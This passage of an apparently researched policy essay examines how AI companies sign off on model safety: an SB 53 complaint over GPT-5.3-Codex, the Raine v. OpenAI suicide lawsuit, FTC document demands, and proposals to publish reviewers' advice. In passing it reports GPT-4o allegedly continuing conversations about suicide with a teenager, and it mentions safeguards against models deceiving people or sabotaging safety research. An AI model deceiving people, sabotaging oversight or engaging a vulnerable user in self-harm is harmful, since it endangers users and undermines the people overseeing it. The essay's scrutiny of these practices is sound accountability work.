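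EU whistleblower law is also broader than California's in that it can protect people who go public if they have already reported a breach and the authorities did not act, or if the danger to the public is imminent. But much of the safety staff at the largest developers works in the United States and Britain, where EU law gives them little protection.

### The first complaint under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which called for protections against such a model misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections and so had violated SB 53.

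In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the critics had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the extra protections only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

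The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The critics have the stronger argument about wording. A company that finds its own rule unclear can amend it before a release, and SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI instead explained its reading of the rule in the safety report that accompanied the model. The law's good-faith exception might help OpenAI against a charge of making misleading statements, but it does not cover failing to follow a framework.

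The dispute over autonomy was about the burden of proof. OpenAI treated the lack of evidence of autonomous ability as enough to go ahead. Six months later, it took the opposite approach with Astra and restricted work because it could not rule out critical hacking ability.

By OpenAI's account, its reviewers agreed with the release, so this was not an override. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it had announced no penalty by early December 2026.

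Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires little more of a company than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Companies also have a legal reason to promise less. *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, an AI-assisted newsletter by Scott, relays a lawyer's warning that a company that breaks a very specific safety promise can face a claim of deceptive marketing. If OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the document that counts under SB 53, the state may find it harder to enforce the more detailed promises in the company's separate Preparedness Framework.

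### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They mainly argue that the product was defective and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They also blame the way OpenAI approved GPT-4o, which makes this the most prominent lawsuit about an AI developer's safety sign-off.

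The Raines' amended complaint, from October 2025, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch up to the day before a Google event. It says OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. According to the complaint, when safety staff demanded more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, "Altman personally overruled them". The Raines are also suing unnamed employees who, they allege, "overrode recommendations to delay launch for safety reasons". If this is true, the launch was an override in the strict sense, not just a compressed review.

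The complaint gives no source for the claim about Altman. It then quotes the employee who said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, which supports the claim that the date was fixed but not the claim that Altman refused a request. The complaint also says that OpenAI's "preparedness team" admitted the tests were squeezed, but the source was one unnamed member who spoke to a newspaper. It quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, on rushed safety work, but he left in February 2024, so he can't have witnessed the GPT-4o tests.

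The allegation may still be true despite these flaws. Plaintiffs are allowed to allege things they believe but cannot yet prove, and staff who felt as rushed as the newspapers reported may well have asked for more time. OpenAI would have any such request and the reply to it, and the two together would largely settle the matter.

OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Insurance Journal (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI and Altman entered a general denial, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. In California, this disputes every allegation, including the one about overruling staff,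 without offering another account of events. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, complained that OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it rushed the model out "without full testing", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports.

Proof that Altman refused the extra time would not show that his refusal contributed to the death. The preparedness team tested for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so another month of those tests might have revealed nothing about conversations with a suicidal teenager.

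The Raines have a better argument about how OpenAI tested for self-harm. Their lawyers point to figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked single questions, but 73.5% of the time in tests with several exchanges, which are closer to how Adam used it. Red teamers with more time might have found this weakness. But the family also alleges that OpenAI deliberately changed the model's instructions so that it would continue conversations about suicide instead of refusing them. If so, more testing might not have changed those instructions.

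A judge in San Francisco grouped the case with eleven others on 3 February 2026. The order, published as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), put all twelve on hold until the court system assigned a judge to manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. In March the state's Judicial Council agreed to coordinate a first batch of ten, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). By early December, there was no publicly reported ruling on the allegation about Altman and no trial date for the Raines.

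Newer plaintiffs have repeated the allegation. In June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both alleged that Altman "personally overruled his safety team". Both also quote the remark about the launch party, so they appear to repeat the same claim rather than independently confirm it.

In a separate, related case, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Any of these cases could force OpenAI to hand over its May 2024 records, just as Musk's lawsuit led to Mira Murati's testimony. But a settlement could keep those records out of public view.

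### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can bring a case without a bereaved family suing. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents, as *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises what a person familiar with the inquiry told Curi. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and make executives testify.

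*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

The published descriptions do not mention records of internal sign-off, but documents about safeguards could easily include reviewers' objections. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so a memo showing that staff doubted an advertised protection would clearly be useful to it. It cannot order a developer to follow its own reviewers' advice. It also has to keep most of what it collects confidential, and the public may see none of it unless the FTC brings a case.

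*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also announced lawsuits against OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands. Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers and social media, so internal safety sign-off is probably not the main subject of the lawsuits.

### Should companies have to publish the advice?

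A developer can currently choose to mention its reviewers only when they agree with it. OpenAI cited its Safety Advisory Group's judgment in defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, but SB 53 would not have required it to report the opposite judgment. US courts deal with a similar problem in government. Federal agencies may normally withhold the advice their staff gave before a decision, but in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) the Supreme Court held that an agency loses this protection for a memo it expressly adopts as the reason for its decision. A comparable rule for AI would be a modest requirement that a company publish what its reviewers wrote, including any reservations, if it publicly relied on their approval.

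Full disclosure would do more, because executives who expected to explain an override in public would want a good reason for it. Customers and investors could also judge the decision without relying on a company that profits from the release.

The main objection, which Harold Price and Willard Libby made in 1956, is that advisers write less frankly when they expect publication. Some evidence for this comes from the committee that sets US interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the Federal Reserve had kept word-for-word records of their meetings, which it then began to publish with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members voiced less disagreement afterwards. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found that less experienced members became more conformist. But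 those members also prepared more thoroughly, and the paper judged this benefit to be somewhat larger.

Safety staff at an AI company have more to lose from publishing an objection than central bankers do. Their employer pays their salary, they often hold much of their wealth in its shares, and a published objection could lower the share price. Outside reviewers like METR can be blunter. A rule that suits outsiders might therefore silence employees, unless it required the company to publish the group's conclusion and the number who disagreed without naming them.

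Lawsuits add a difficulty that the AEC's advisers did not face. A written request for more time would be very useful to the Raines' lawyers, so a cautious company might tell its staff to raise doubts only in conversation. A law that required companies to publish only existing documents would strengthen that temptation, so legislators would also have to make reviewers put a recommendation in writing before every release.

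Some advice is too dangerous to publish in full, since a memo on why a filter fails could help people defeat it. SB 53 already allows companies to remove such details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The state could also receive reviewers' conclusions in confidence, through the channel it uses for assessments of internal use. Employees would have less to fear from that than from publication, though the public would have to trust officials to act on the conclusions.

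Delaying publication is another possibility, but the Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be far too long for AI, where a company may replace a model within months. Publishing the reviewers' conclusion 90 days after release would be too late to influence the launch, but many people would still be using the model, and the company probably would not yet have decided on the next one.
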